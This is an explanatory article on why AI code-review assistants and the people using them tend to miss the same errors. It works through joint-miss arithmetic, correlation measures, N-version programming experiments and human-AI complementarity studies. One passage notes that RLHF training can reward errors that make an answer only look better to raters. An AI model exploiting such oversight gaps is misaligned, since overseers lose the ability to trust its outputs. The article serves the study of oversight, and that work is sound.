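# Shared blind spots of AI review assistants and the people who rely on them

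## What does it mean for a review assistant and its user to share a blind spot?

A review assistant is an AI system that points out possible errors in a piece of work to a human reviewer, who makes the final judgement. Programmers use review assistants to check code, radiologists use them to read scans, and AI companies give them to the people who grade the outputs of language models. No assistant finds every error, and the harm done by the errors it misses depends on whether the reviewer finds them anyway. The assistant and the reviewer share a blind spot to the extent that they tend to miss the same errors.

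Suppose an engineer at an online shop has to approve 400 lines of code from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software largely on its own. A review assistant has already checked the code and left two correct comments. One is about a file that the code opens but never closes, and the other is about a loop that stops one item too early. The code also contains a third bug. When a payment request times out, the program sends it again without checking whether the first request went through, so some customers will pay twice. The assistant has left no comment on those lines.

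The engineer may still catch the third bug if she reads the payment code anyway and stops at the retry. She may also read it carefully and find nothing wrong, because the fault only shows if she thinks about what the payment company's computers were doing in the meantime. Or she may skim the rest and approve it because she has dealt with two good comments and sees no others, though on another day she would have caught the bug. The shop double-charges its customers in both of the last two cases, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

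### Who checks whom

The coding agent in this example is the overseen model, the AI system whose output is under review. The assistant comments on that output. The engineer is an assisted reviewer because she sees the comments, and would be an unassisted reviewer without them. Outside software, there is often no overseen model. For example, a radiologist and her assistant both look at an X-ray that no AI produced, but the question is still whether they miss the same things.

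The parties can also overlap. The AI company OpenAI uses an assistant to review every pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval) in its internal code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about that system, Trębacz noted that the code generator and the code reviewer are part of the same model.

The most obvious reason to use review assistants is the volume of code to review. Coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to GitHub data cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The same paper cites Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which found that 31.3% more pull requests went through without review in organisations' periods of highest AI adoption than in their periods of lowest adoption. At the AI developer Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in a year. *Bringing Code Review to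 Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its own review assistant, adds that customers report many pull requests being skimmed when they need a close read. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, identifies human attention as the scarce resource. The realistic alternative to assisted review is therefore often a hurried review or none, and any fair judgement of assistants has to take that into account.

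The other reason is difficulty. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes outputs that grow longer and more complex with each generation of models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify one, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, she can quickly judge whether it is real. Researchers call this kind of help scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. Both terms refer to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The second AI saves the lawyer time only on the flaws it points to. To find any others, she would still have to read the several thousand pages.

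A missed error has further consequences when a model is trained on the reviewer's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Training does not penalise an error that the raters miss, and it rewards the error if it makes the answer look better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good.

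### Why the same error gets past both

If the engineer approves the double charge, it becomes a joint miss, an error that neither the assistant nor the reviewer catches. The most informative measure of joint misses is the conditional catch rate, the share of the assistant's misses that the reviewer catches.

Some invented numbers help to separate the causes of a shared blind spot. Suppose a few months of code changes contain 100 bugs. An engineer working alone would find 60 of them, while the assistant flags 80 and misses 20. If her misses were unrelated to the assistant's, she would find 60% of those 20 on her own, or 12. She finds only 9, because some bugs are hard for both people and machines, and the assistant's misses contain more than their share of these. Shared difficulty is this overlap, which exists before the engineer has seen any of the assistant's comments.

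If she instead reviews the code with the assistant's comments on her screen and finds only 5 of the same 20 bugs, her conditional catch rate falls from 45% to 25%. The four additional misses are due to induced dependence, the extra overlap that appears because seeing the assistant's output changed what she looked for or concluded. Of the 15 joint misses, chance alone accounts for 8, shared difficulty for 3 and induced dependence for 4. Over-reliance, in the strict sense, means doing worse with the assistant than without it on the items where the assistant is wrong, as she does here in dropping from 9 to 5.

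The idea of shared difficulty comes from research on software reliability. Eckhardt and Lee modelled how separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write, protect and attack software, draws on their model. It also describes induced blind spots, which arise when a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view. That person no longer counts as an independent check, however different human and machine errors were to begin with. Whether an engineer is an independent reviewer therefore depends on which assistant she uses and how she works with it.

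The distinction matters because the two kinds of joint miss need different remedies. Reading the code before the comments appeared might help the engineer catch the four bugs, but not the other three, which need a different check, such as an automated test that simulates a payment timing out. Both kinds of miss look identical in a log of approved changes. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the same or similar reviewers would have found without the assistant.

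### Two things called "omission"

In research on automation, an omission error is a person's failure to act because the machine gave no warning. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe an operator who does not react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. The engineer who skims past the retry code commits an omission error in this sense, although the faulty lines are right there on her screen. (The matching term, commission error, covers following advice that is wrong, such as "repairing" a line that was correct.)

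Writers on AI-generated documents often use "omission" in a different sense. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on legal AI, uses it for content that a document should contain but doesn't, such as a controlling precedent the AI never cited or a material fact it left out. Nothing in the text points to the gap, and Williams argues that a reader can find it only by redoing the work the tool was meant to save.

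Missing content can lead to an omission error. This happens if the coding agent never wrote a check on who may issue refunds, the assistant did not flag its absence, and the engineer relied on the lack of a flag. Missing content is also a plausible source of shared difficulty, since the assistant and the engineer review the same work and nothing in it points to the problem. Still, "missing content" is the safer name for the gap in the work, because "omission error" describes what the reviewer did, and an experiment that counts one has not counted the other.

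### Two opposed expectations

The hope is that an AI assistant frees reviewers to look where the assistant is weak. GitHub, which sells such an assistant, states this most plainly in *Code review in the age of AI*. In its account, the AI catches routine problems such as typos, unused arguments and familiar patterns like an opening for a database attack. Developers can then concentrate on questions of judgement, such as whether to split a service in two or whether to build the feature at all. In the online shop, the engineer no longer has to look for unclosed files and can use that time to review the payment code.

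There is a decent argument for this hope. Jain and colleagues start from the premise that people and AI systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so together they could make better judgements than either alone. Ghanem supports the premise by arguing that human reviewers and generative models are trained differently, on different data and with different objectives, so their failures should overlap less than those of two similar models. But the reviewer also has to put the time she saves back into the same review and know where the assistant is weak. With forty other changes in the queue, she may well spend that time on the next one, and she can't learn the assistant's weaknesses from a list of its successful finds.

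The opposite expectation is that reviewers come to check only what the assistant flags. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the article version of the OpenAI talk, call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. The design of their own assistant gives this worry some support. OpenAI gave up some recall (the share of real problems that the tool flags) for higher precision (the share of its flags that are real problems), on the grounds that developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The assistant is meant to comment only where the expected benefit of a finding outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

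This is a sensible choice for a product that people have to want to use. It also means that the assistant leaves some real bugs unflagged by design, so the lack of a comment is weaker evidence of sound code than it looks. The better the comments are, the easier this is to forget. An engineer who has seen fifty correct flags in a row has learned that the flags are reliable, but she has learned almost nothing about the code the assistant didn't flag.

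Explanations may add to the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the point of having a person there. Letting an automated aid replace one's own checking is called automation bias, and it need not involve laziness. Alberdi and colleagues caution that the term "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong causes and so lead to remedies that do not work. It may be reasonable for a reviewer with too much to read to spend less time on whatever the assistant passed, even though the double charge still goes out.

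The disagreement is about whether assistance raises or lowers the conditional catch rate. If it frees reviewers to focus on the right places, they should catch more of the assistant's misses than they would unassisted, but if they rely on the flags instead of reading for themselves, they should catch fewer. Both could happen, in different reviewers or with different kinds of error.

### Why average accuracy does not decide it

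Giving some reviewers an assistant and seeing whether they find more errors overall can't distinguish between the two expectations, because both predict that they will. The invented bugs above show why, assuming for simplicity that the engineer accepts every correct flag and that there are no false alarms.

| How the engineer works | Found among the 80 bugs the assistant flags | Found among the 20 it misses | Total |
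|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Assisted, with more attention to unflagged code | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| Assisted, with attention mostly on the flags | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Accepts every flag and reads nothing | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Every form of assistance finds more bugs than the engineer working alone, even the one in which she does no reviewing. With the assistant's help she finds 85, more than her own 60 or the assistant's 80. But if she had read the code alone first and then added the assistant's flags to her own list, the total would have been 89. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 60 to 85 could easily report that the assistant makes people better reviewers, without noticing the four lost bugs.

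The same thing happens with judgements of whether an item is right or wrong, where false alarms also count. Shi and colleagues therefore measure human accuracy separately on the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. Overall accuracy can rise or stay level while reviewers correct fewer of the AI's errors, as long as they agree with it more often when it is right. As the AI improves, agreeing with it is correct on more of the items, so overall accuracy becomes a weaker measure of independent checking.

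When a person and an AI together do better than either alone, that does not show that anyone is checking the AI's work. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple strategy that could produce this result, in which the person answers the question herself if she knows the answer and otherwise defers to the model. The pair does well because she contributes some knowledge that the model lacks. But she never examines the model's reasoning and has no way to spot its errors outside what she already knew. As models improve, fewer of their errors fall within what she knows, and on everything else her verdict is the model's answer.

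## How many errors slip through when the two tend to miss the same ones?

Suppose the assistant again catches 80 of 100 errors and the reviewer would catch 60 on her own. The engineer in the online shop could find 9 of the 20 errors the assistant missed, but with the same two catch rates, a reviewer could also find far fewer.

If her misses are independent of the assistant's, she catches 60% of the 20 errors it misses, which is 12, and 8 escape. Now suppose she would catch only 4 of the 20. She still finds 60 errors alone, but the assistant also flags 56 of those, so 16 errors escape. The 8 additional escapes come entirely from shared difficulty, because she has not yet seen the assistant's output. If seeing it halves her catch from 4 to 2, induced dependence adds 2 joint misses and 18 errors escape. If she reads nothing and accepts the assistant's flags, all 20 escape.

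| How the reviewer works | Caught among the assistant's 20 misses | Errors that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | – | 40 |
| Assisted, misses independent | 12 | 8 |
| Assisted, with shared difficulty | 4 | 16 |
| Assisted, with shared difficulty and induced dependence | 2 | 18 |
| Accepts every flag and reads nothing | 0 | 20 |

The assisted rows again assume that the reviewer accepts every correct flag. A company that brings in the assistant and sees escapes fall from 40 to 18 has made a real improvement. But the flags alone account for 20 of the 22 additional errors it now stops, so it would lose only the other 2 if the reviewer stopped reading. The difference between 8 escapes and 18 is clearer when compared with the assistant's 20 misses than with the original 40, because the reviewer catches 60% of those misses in the first case and only 10% in the second.

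### The formula and the coefficient phi

Write *a* for the assistant's miss rate, here 0.2, and *h* for the reviewer's unassisted miss rate, here 0.4. Then

joint miss rate = *a* × *h* + covariance

The product, 0.08, is the rate at which both would miss an error if their misses were independent. The covariance is the actual rate minus this product, here 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. It is positive when the two tend to miss the same errors and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

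The size of the covariance depends partly on how many errors the two miss in the first place, so researchers often rescale it. The result is the coefficient phi:

phi = covariance ÷ √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *h*(1 − *h*))

In the example, the square root is 0.196 and phi is about 0.41. A phi of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a phi of 1 means that the two miss exactly the same errors, which can't happen when one misses 20 errors and the other 40. With these miss rates, phi can range from −0.41, when she catches all 20 errors the assistant misses and no errors slip through, to 0.61, when she misses all 20.

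*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI auditor that checks another AI system. If both have the same miss rate and their misses correlate perfectly, the auditor adds nothing, however good it looks on its own.

Phi is informative here only if it comes from the reviewer's unassisted work. Once she has seen the assistant's flags and accepted the correct ones, that alone makes her catches overlap with the assistant's. In the table row where her unassisted misses are independent of the assistant's, phi between her assisted verdicts and the assistant's would still be 0.59.

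*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, recording who was right about each of 999 images. The correlation between people and any single model was 0.26 to 0.34, while the models correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. These figures are only a rough guide to misses, because they count every wrong answer, including any genuine images mistaken for fakes. In the running example, the human–AI range would mean 13 to 15 escapes, which is fewer than 16 but well above the 8 expected if misses were independent.

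Phi should be read together with the miss rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text whose misses had a phi of 0.43 on one test set, close to the value in the running example. The second detector missed 36% of the texts that the first missed and 4% of those that the first caught. The reviewer in the example misses 80% of the errors that the assistant misses and 30% of those that the assistant catches. Although the two pairs have nearly the same phi, the second detector catches 64% of what the first misses, while the reviewer catches only 20% of what the assistant misses.

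Many estimates leave out the covariance. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make laboratories safer as a second check on people. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, his table gives a joint failure rate of 20% × 30%, or 6%. If their errors were correlated with a phi of 0.41, the rate would be about 13.5%. Radpour does say that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors, which he expects because a language model does not get tired on a night shift or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. This is a good argument about lapses of attention, but a weaker one about hazards that a rested and attentive researcher would also fail to recognise.

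### Why separate work still fails together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions run at once and take a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, this would greatly reduce failures, because small failure rates become tiny when multiplied together.

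In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The organisers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

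Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Copying can't easily explain the pattern, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson initially examined appeared at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which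 parts of the problem had been hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered a single application and concluded only that voting may bring less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, so voting could still be worthwhile.

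Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate programmers should be expected to fail together. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the share of all the programmers who might have been hired whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random then fail together at this rate:

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

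The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because the variance is zero only in that case. For example, two coins might each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the condition picked at random before each toss of the pair. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. They actually do so on 26%, because the condition affects both coins, even though neither coin influences the other.

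Uneven difficulty can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, almost every input is easy and a few are hard. A vote among five programs then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. A low average failure rate doesn't prevent this, because the overlap in failures comes from the spread of difficulty.

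*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the theory from writing programs to finding faults, which is closer to reviewing. In this version, each fault has one difficulty for the first checking method and another for the second. The rate at which both methods miss a fault exceeds the product of their separate miss rates exactly when the two difficulties have a positive covariance, meaning that faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other.

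This is enough to produce the 16 escapes in the running example, even if the assistant and the reviewer never interact. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are so easy that both always catch them. The other 50 are hard, and the assistant misses each with probability 0.4 and the reviewer with probability 0.8. The assistant then misses 20 errors and the reviewer 40, as before. The reviewer is no more likely to miss a given hard error when the assistant has missed it. Both still miss 50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16 errors, because every error the assistant misses is a hard one.

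Littlewood and colleagues also found that repeating the same method can never do better than two independent passes would, and in practice does worse, because the second pass tends to miss what the first one missed. They found that two different methods can do better than independence if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. The division of labour that GitHub hopes for between AI and developers would be a negative covariance of this kind. A weaker assistant could then be the better choice. If it caught only 70 of the 100 errors, but the reviewer would find 25 of the 30 it missed, 5 errors would escape instead of 16.

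Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors by the components they share with the system under audit, such as the underlying model and the tools. A human reviewer shares none of these with an AI. But Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the two can still miss the same errors because those errors are hard to catch, and that no list of components records this overlap.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the same missile specification to AI coding agents. Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions, where many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing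 them. Shared faults in the 1986 programs had also clustered in the geometry. Students in the 1980s and AI agents in 2026 therefore had trouble with the same kind of sub-problem, which suggests, but does not prove, that people and AI find some of the same things hard.

The repeat also shows that a second opinion can still help when failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly conclude from the wider literature that diverse versions can be expected to bring some gain. Working out how much requires assessing the actual dependence between the versions, which is hard.

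### What changes when the reviewer sees the output

Unlike programs in a vote, which do not see each other's answers, an assisted reviewer sees the tool's. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents two models of this situation for breast screening. The tool in its case study marks suspicious features on X-ray images, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The models cover only patients who have cancer, so a failure always means that the reader did not recall someone they should have.

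The "parallel detection" model assumes that the reader uses the tool as its designers intended. She examines the films alone, then looks at the tool's marks and gives any new feature the same attention as the ones she found herself. A feature is noticed if either the reader or the tool catches it, so the chance that both miss it is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, as in the formula above. The reader must then judge correctly, without the tool's help, whether the feature looks like cancer.

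Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers work this way. A reader may not notice and judge in separate steps, and nothing forces her to finish her own search before she looks at the tool's marks. If she looks sooner, her unassisted miss rate may be a poor guide to how she performs with the tool.

Their "sequential" model therefore makes no assumption about how the tool affects her. It asks only how often the reader fails when the machine has succeeded and how often she fails when the machine has failed. Call these rates *S* and *F*, and let *m* be the machine's own failure rate. Then

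system failure rate = *S* × (1 − *m*) + *F* × *m* = *S* + *m* × (*F* − *S*)

The difference *F* − *S* is their index *t*(*x*), where *x* stands for a class of similar cases. If *t* is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. If *t* is 0, she fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. When *t* is positive, a better machine lowers the system's failure rate, but only to a floor of *S*, because the second term disappears when *m* reaches zero. The rate can fall below *S* only if the reader also changes.

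In the running example with 18 escapes, *m* is 0.2, *F* is 0.9 and *S* is 0, so the system fails on 18% of errors. The floor is zero only because the reviewer accepts every correct flag. If she wrongly dismissed one correct flag in 20, she would let 4 of the 80 flagged errors through, and 22 errors would escape instead of 18. Even with a perfect assistant, 5 of every 100 errors would then escape.

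The floor can be much higher in screening. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures, which they chose to be of a realistic size:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine's failure rate, *m* | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader's failure rate when the machine fails, *F* | 0.18 | 0.90 |
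| Reader's failure rate when the machine succeeds, *S* | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Index *t* = *F* − *S* | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| System failure rate | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Suppose the tool's makers can cut its failures to a tenth of their current number, but only for one class of cases. Easy cases might look like the obvious target because they make up nine in ten field cases.

| Version of the tool | System failure rate in the trial | System failure rate in the field |
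|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times fewer failures on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times fewer failures on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 |

The improvement on easy cases barely helps, because the reader's failure rate there is nearly the same whether or not the tool marks the cancer. On difficult cases, a correct mark cuts her failure rate from 0.90 to 0.40, so an improvement there helps far more, even though it affects only a tenth of the field cases. But even a tool that never failed would leave the field rate at 0.166, because readers still dismiss some cancers that the tool has marked.

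In the field, averages alone underestimate how often the system fails. The tool's average failure rate is 0.104 and the average *t* is 0.086. Multiplying them and adding the average floor of 0.166 gives a predicted system failure rate of about 0.175. The actual rate is 0.189, because the tool fails most often on the cases where the reader depends on it most. Strigini and colleagues express this difference as a second covariance, between the tool's failure rate and *t*. Predicting how an assistant will perform somewhere new therefore requires knowing the mix of cases there and how both the tool and the reader perform on each kind.

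The calculation also assumes that the reader behaves the same way after the tool improves. She might become less attentive as she learns to trust it, which would raise *F*. Strigini and colleagues thought this less likely for small improvements in breast screening. Fewer than 1% of patients have cancer, so a reader may see too few of the tool's misses to notice that they have become rarer. In code review, the engineer sees the assistant's comments every day, so there is less reason to assume that her habits stay fixed.

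### A high index without any influence

The index *t* combines the benefit of correct flags with the harm of missing ones, so a high value isn't enough to conclude that readers rely on the assistant. In the running example, a reviewer whose misses are fully independent of the assistant's, and who accepts its correct flags, has a *t* of 0.4, although she has lost none of her own ability to find errors.

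Strigini and colleagues also warn that a high *t* can appear when the machine has no effect on the reader. This happens if a seemingly uniform class mixes easy and difficult cases. Suppose a team reviews 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones with an assistant whose comments everyone ignores. The assistant misses 10 of the easy bugs and 50 of the hard ones. The reviewers miss 10% of the easy bugs and 80% of the hard ones, whatever the assistant does, so *t* is zero within each group.

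An analyst who does not know which bugs are hard sees only the pooled figures. Reviewers missed 41 of the 60 bugs that the assistant missed (68%) and 49 of the 140 that it caught (35%), which gives an index of 0.33. The analyst might well conclude that reviewers stop looking when the assistant flags nothing. She might then redesign the tool to keep them alert, but this would not change which bugs they miss, because they were already ignoring it.

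For this reason, Strigini and colleagues prefer to call *t* a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the reader's successes and failures follow the machine's. Sorting cases more finely by difficulty would help separate influence from difficulty, but they caution that this might take larger trials and might not be feasible.

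## When can a human and an AI together judge better than either alone?

In most of the examples so far, the reviewer could only add to what the assistant found, because she accepted every correct flag and raised no false alarms. In many review jobs, the reviewer can also make the result worse. An engineer judging whether a code change is safe to merge, or a rater judging whether an answer is true, may replace the assistant's correct verdict with a wrong one. This makes it much harder to achieve complementarity, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone.

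### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

Suppose the assistant and the engineer separately judge the same 100 code changes as safe or unsafe, with these invented results:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Engineer wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Shi and colleagues use "opportunity" for the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, here 8%, and "risk" for the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong, here 18%. They compare real teams with an imaginary "oracle", which picks the right verdict whenever either party has it. The oracle would be right on 62 + 8 + 18 = 88 changes, 8 more than the assistant and 18 more than the engineer.

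The same reasoning works for any such table. The assistant's accuracy is the both-right cell plus the risk, the engineer's is the both-right cell plus the opportunity, and the oracle's is all three. The oracle therefore beats the assistant by exactly the opportunity and the engineer by exactly the risk, which gives

oracle gain over the better party = the smaller of opportunity and risk

Overlapping errors reduce this gain. If the two parties' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6 changes (20% of 30), and the oracle would gain 14 points over the assistant instead of 8.

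### Whom to believe

Real teams have no oracle to tell them who is right. The engineer and the assistant disagree on 26 changes, and the assistant is right about 18 of them. If they settled each disagreement by coin toss, they would average 75 correct verdicts, fewer than the 80 the assistant gets alone. The pair gains a correct verdict each time the engineer rightly overrules the assistant and loses one each time she wrongly does. To beat the assistant, she therefore has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, although she is right in fewer than a third of their disagreements overall. If she overrules it ten times and is right six times, the pair scores 82. If she is right only four times, it scores 78, which is worse than the assistant alone. Complementarity requires the two to make different errors, but it also requires someone to know whom to believe on each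 item.

Confidence is one possible guide to combining human and AI judgments. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two networks or one of each. Nobody saw a network's answer before giving their own, so the networks could not influence people's answers.

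The researchers tested whether a person paired with a network would beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is different from testing whether the mixed pair beats its better member alone. The mixed pair often beat both other pairs. Two people's confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.7, as did two networks' scores, while a person's and a network's had a correlation of only about 0.4. (Correlations between confidence scores are not directly comparable with phi.) A person can therefore do better paired with a network than with a second person, even if the network is less accurate than she is.

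But independence can make up for only so much inaccuracy. In the model, each party has a strength, which is its ability to tell the right label from the wrong ones. For a person of strength *h* and a network of strength *m*, with correlation ρ between them,

combined strength = √((*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

For two people of equal strength, this reduces to *h* × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)). Steyvers and colleagues plotted their predictions with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. With those values, the formula predicts that the mixed pair will outperform both other pairs only if the network's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Even with no correlation between person and network, the range would widen only to about 0.5 to 2.4.

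Mixed pairs were also more accurate when the model had both parties' confidence as well as their labels. On the most distorted photographs, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 72.2%.

In assisted review, the reviewer has to merge her own judgment with the AI's in her head. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people do this. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, while seeing an AI's recommendation and confidence. In many earlier studies the AI had been far more accurate than the people, so Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the two were similarly accurate.

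Teams of a person and an AI were more accurate than either alone on beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions. On beer reviews, the teams reached 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unassisted people. Their accuracy was about a fifth higher than that of unassisted people on the law school questions, but only 2.2% higher on book reviews. Few book reviews were both hard for people and judged correctly by the AI, so the AI could offer little help. Most people correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so the small gain does not mean that their errors overlapped more. Unassisted people still misjudged about 15% of book reviews in a pilot, probably through scattered slips, and people who make such slips have little reason to defer to the AI.

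Bansal and colleagues also tried adding explanations of the AI's answer. People then accepted the answer more often whether it was right or wrong, and team accuracy did not improve significantly. The good results without explanations came under favourable conditions, because participants learned after every item whether they had been right. Such feedback makes it much easier to work out whom to believe. A code reviewer may not find out whether she was right for months, or may never find out.

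An AI whose errors differ from a person's may also lose her trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models someone who keeps her own answer when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the confident items. Suppose it agrees with her on 95% of those, and retraining it to be better where she is weak lowers the agreement to 70%. She then follows the improved advice only 70% of the time when she is unsure.

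Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AI models, one that agrees with the person where she is confident and one that corrects her elsewhere. In simulations based on real data about human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. However, such an assistant would endorse the reviewer's confident mistakes, which is a drawback for oversight.

### Two attempts at a theorem

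Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, look for the exact point at which complementarity becomes impossible. They consider yes-or-no questions on which the human and the AI each give an answer and a confidence score. Each one's evidence follows a bell curve, with a higher mean when the true answer is yes and the same spread either way. A rule then combines the two answers and confidence scores into a final answer. The theory does not cover discussions in which the two come up with something new.

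According to their theorem, such a rule can beat the better party only if the error correlation (measured as phi) is below a threshold ρ\*. When both parties have the same accuracy *a*, and *a* is close to 50%, the threshold is roughly *a*.

Their plain-language explanation does not fit this result. They write that two parties with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8, and that near-perfect parties need one close to zero. But if the threshold equals the accuracy, it rises with accuracy, so near-perfect parties should be able to tolerate almost any correlation. Their full formula for ρ\* simplifies to *a*² ÷ (1 − *a*) when both parties have accuracy *a*. At 80% accuracy this gives 3.2, which imposes no limit because a correlation cannot exceed 1. They note in a footnote that the formula is exact only near chance, so they should not have applied it to the 80% example.

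A direct calculation shows what overlap can do by itself. When both parties have accuracy *a*, opportunity and risk are equal, and

oracle gain = *a* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − phi)

| Accuracy of each party | Threshold from the formula | Oracle gain if phi is 0.4 | Oracle gain if phi is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 15.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 60% | 0.9 | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 80% | 3.2 | 9.6 points | 3.2 points |
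| 95% | 18.1 | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |

The gain never reaches zero while phi is below 1, but it shrinks as accuracy rises because there are fewer errors left to correct. Perhaps the explanation was meant to describe this decline, but the decline does not create a threshold.

In this set-up, the confidence scores carry all of each party's evidence. If that evidence is jointly normal (the usual assumption for two correlated bell curves), Steyvers and colleagues' formula applies, and two equally strong parties together have √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)) times the strength of one, which is more than 1 for any correlation ρ below 1. The claim of impossibility therefore looks wrong for equally accurate parties. A hard limit could still exist if the scores did not show which party to believe.

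The data in the same paper support a weaker claim, that less correlated errors go with larger gains, even if there is no sharp cut-off. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data on distorted photographs as 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model. Pairs with an error correlation below the paper's threshold gained 4.2 points on average over the better of the two, while those above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

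Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely gain from an AI when she does not know how good it is. She can easily compare its forecasts with her own, but finding out the truth is hard. She knows only a minimum for how closely its forecasts track the truth. The pair only has to beat the person alone, which is easier than complementarity, where it must also beat the AI alone.

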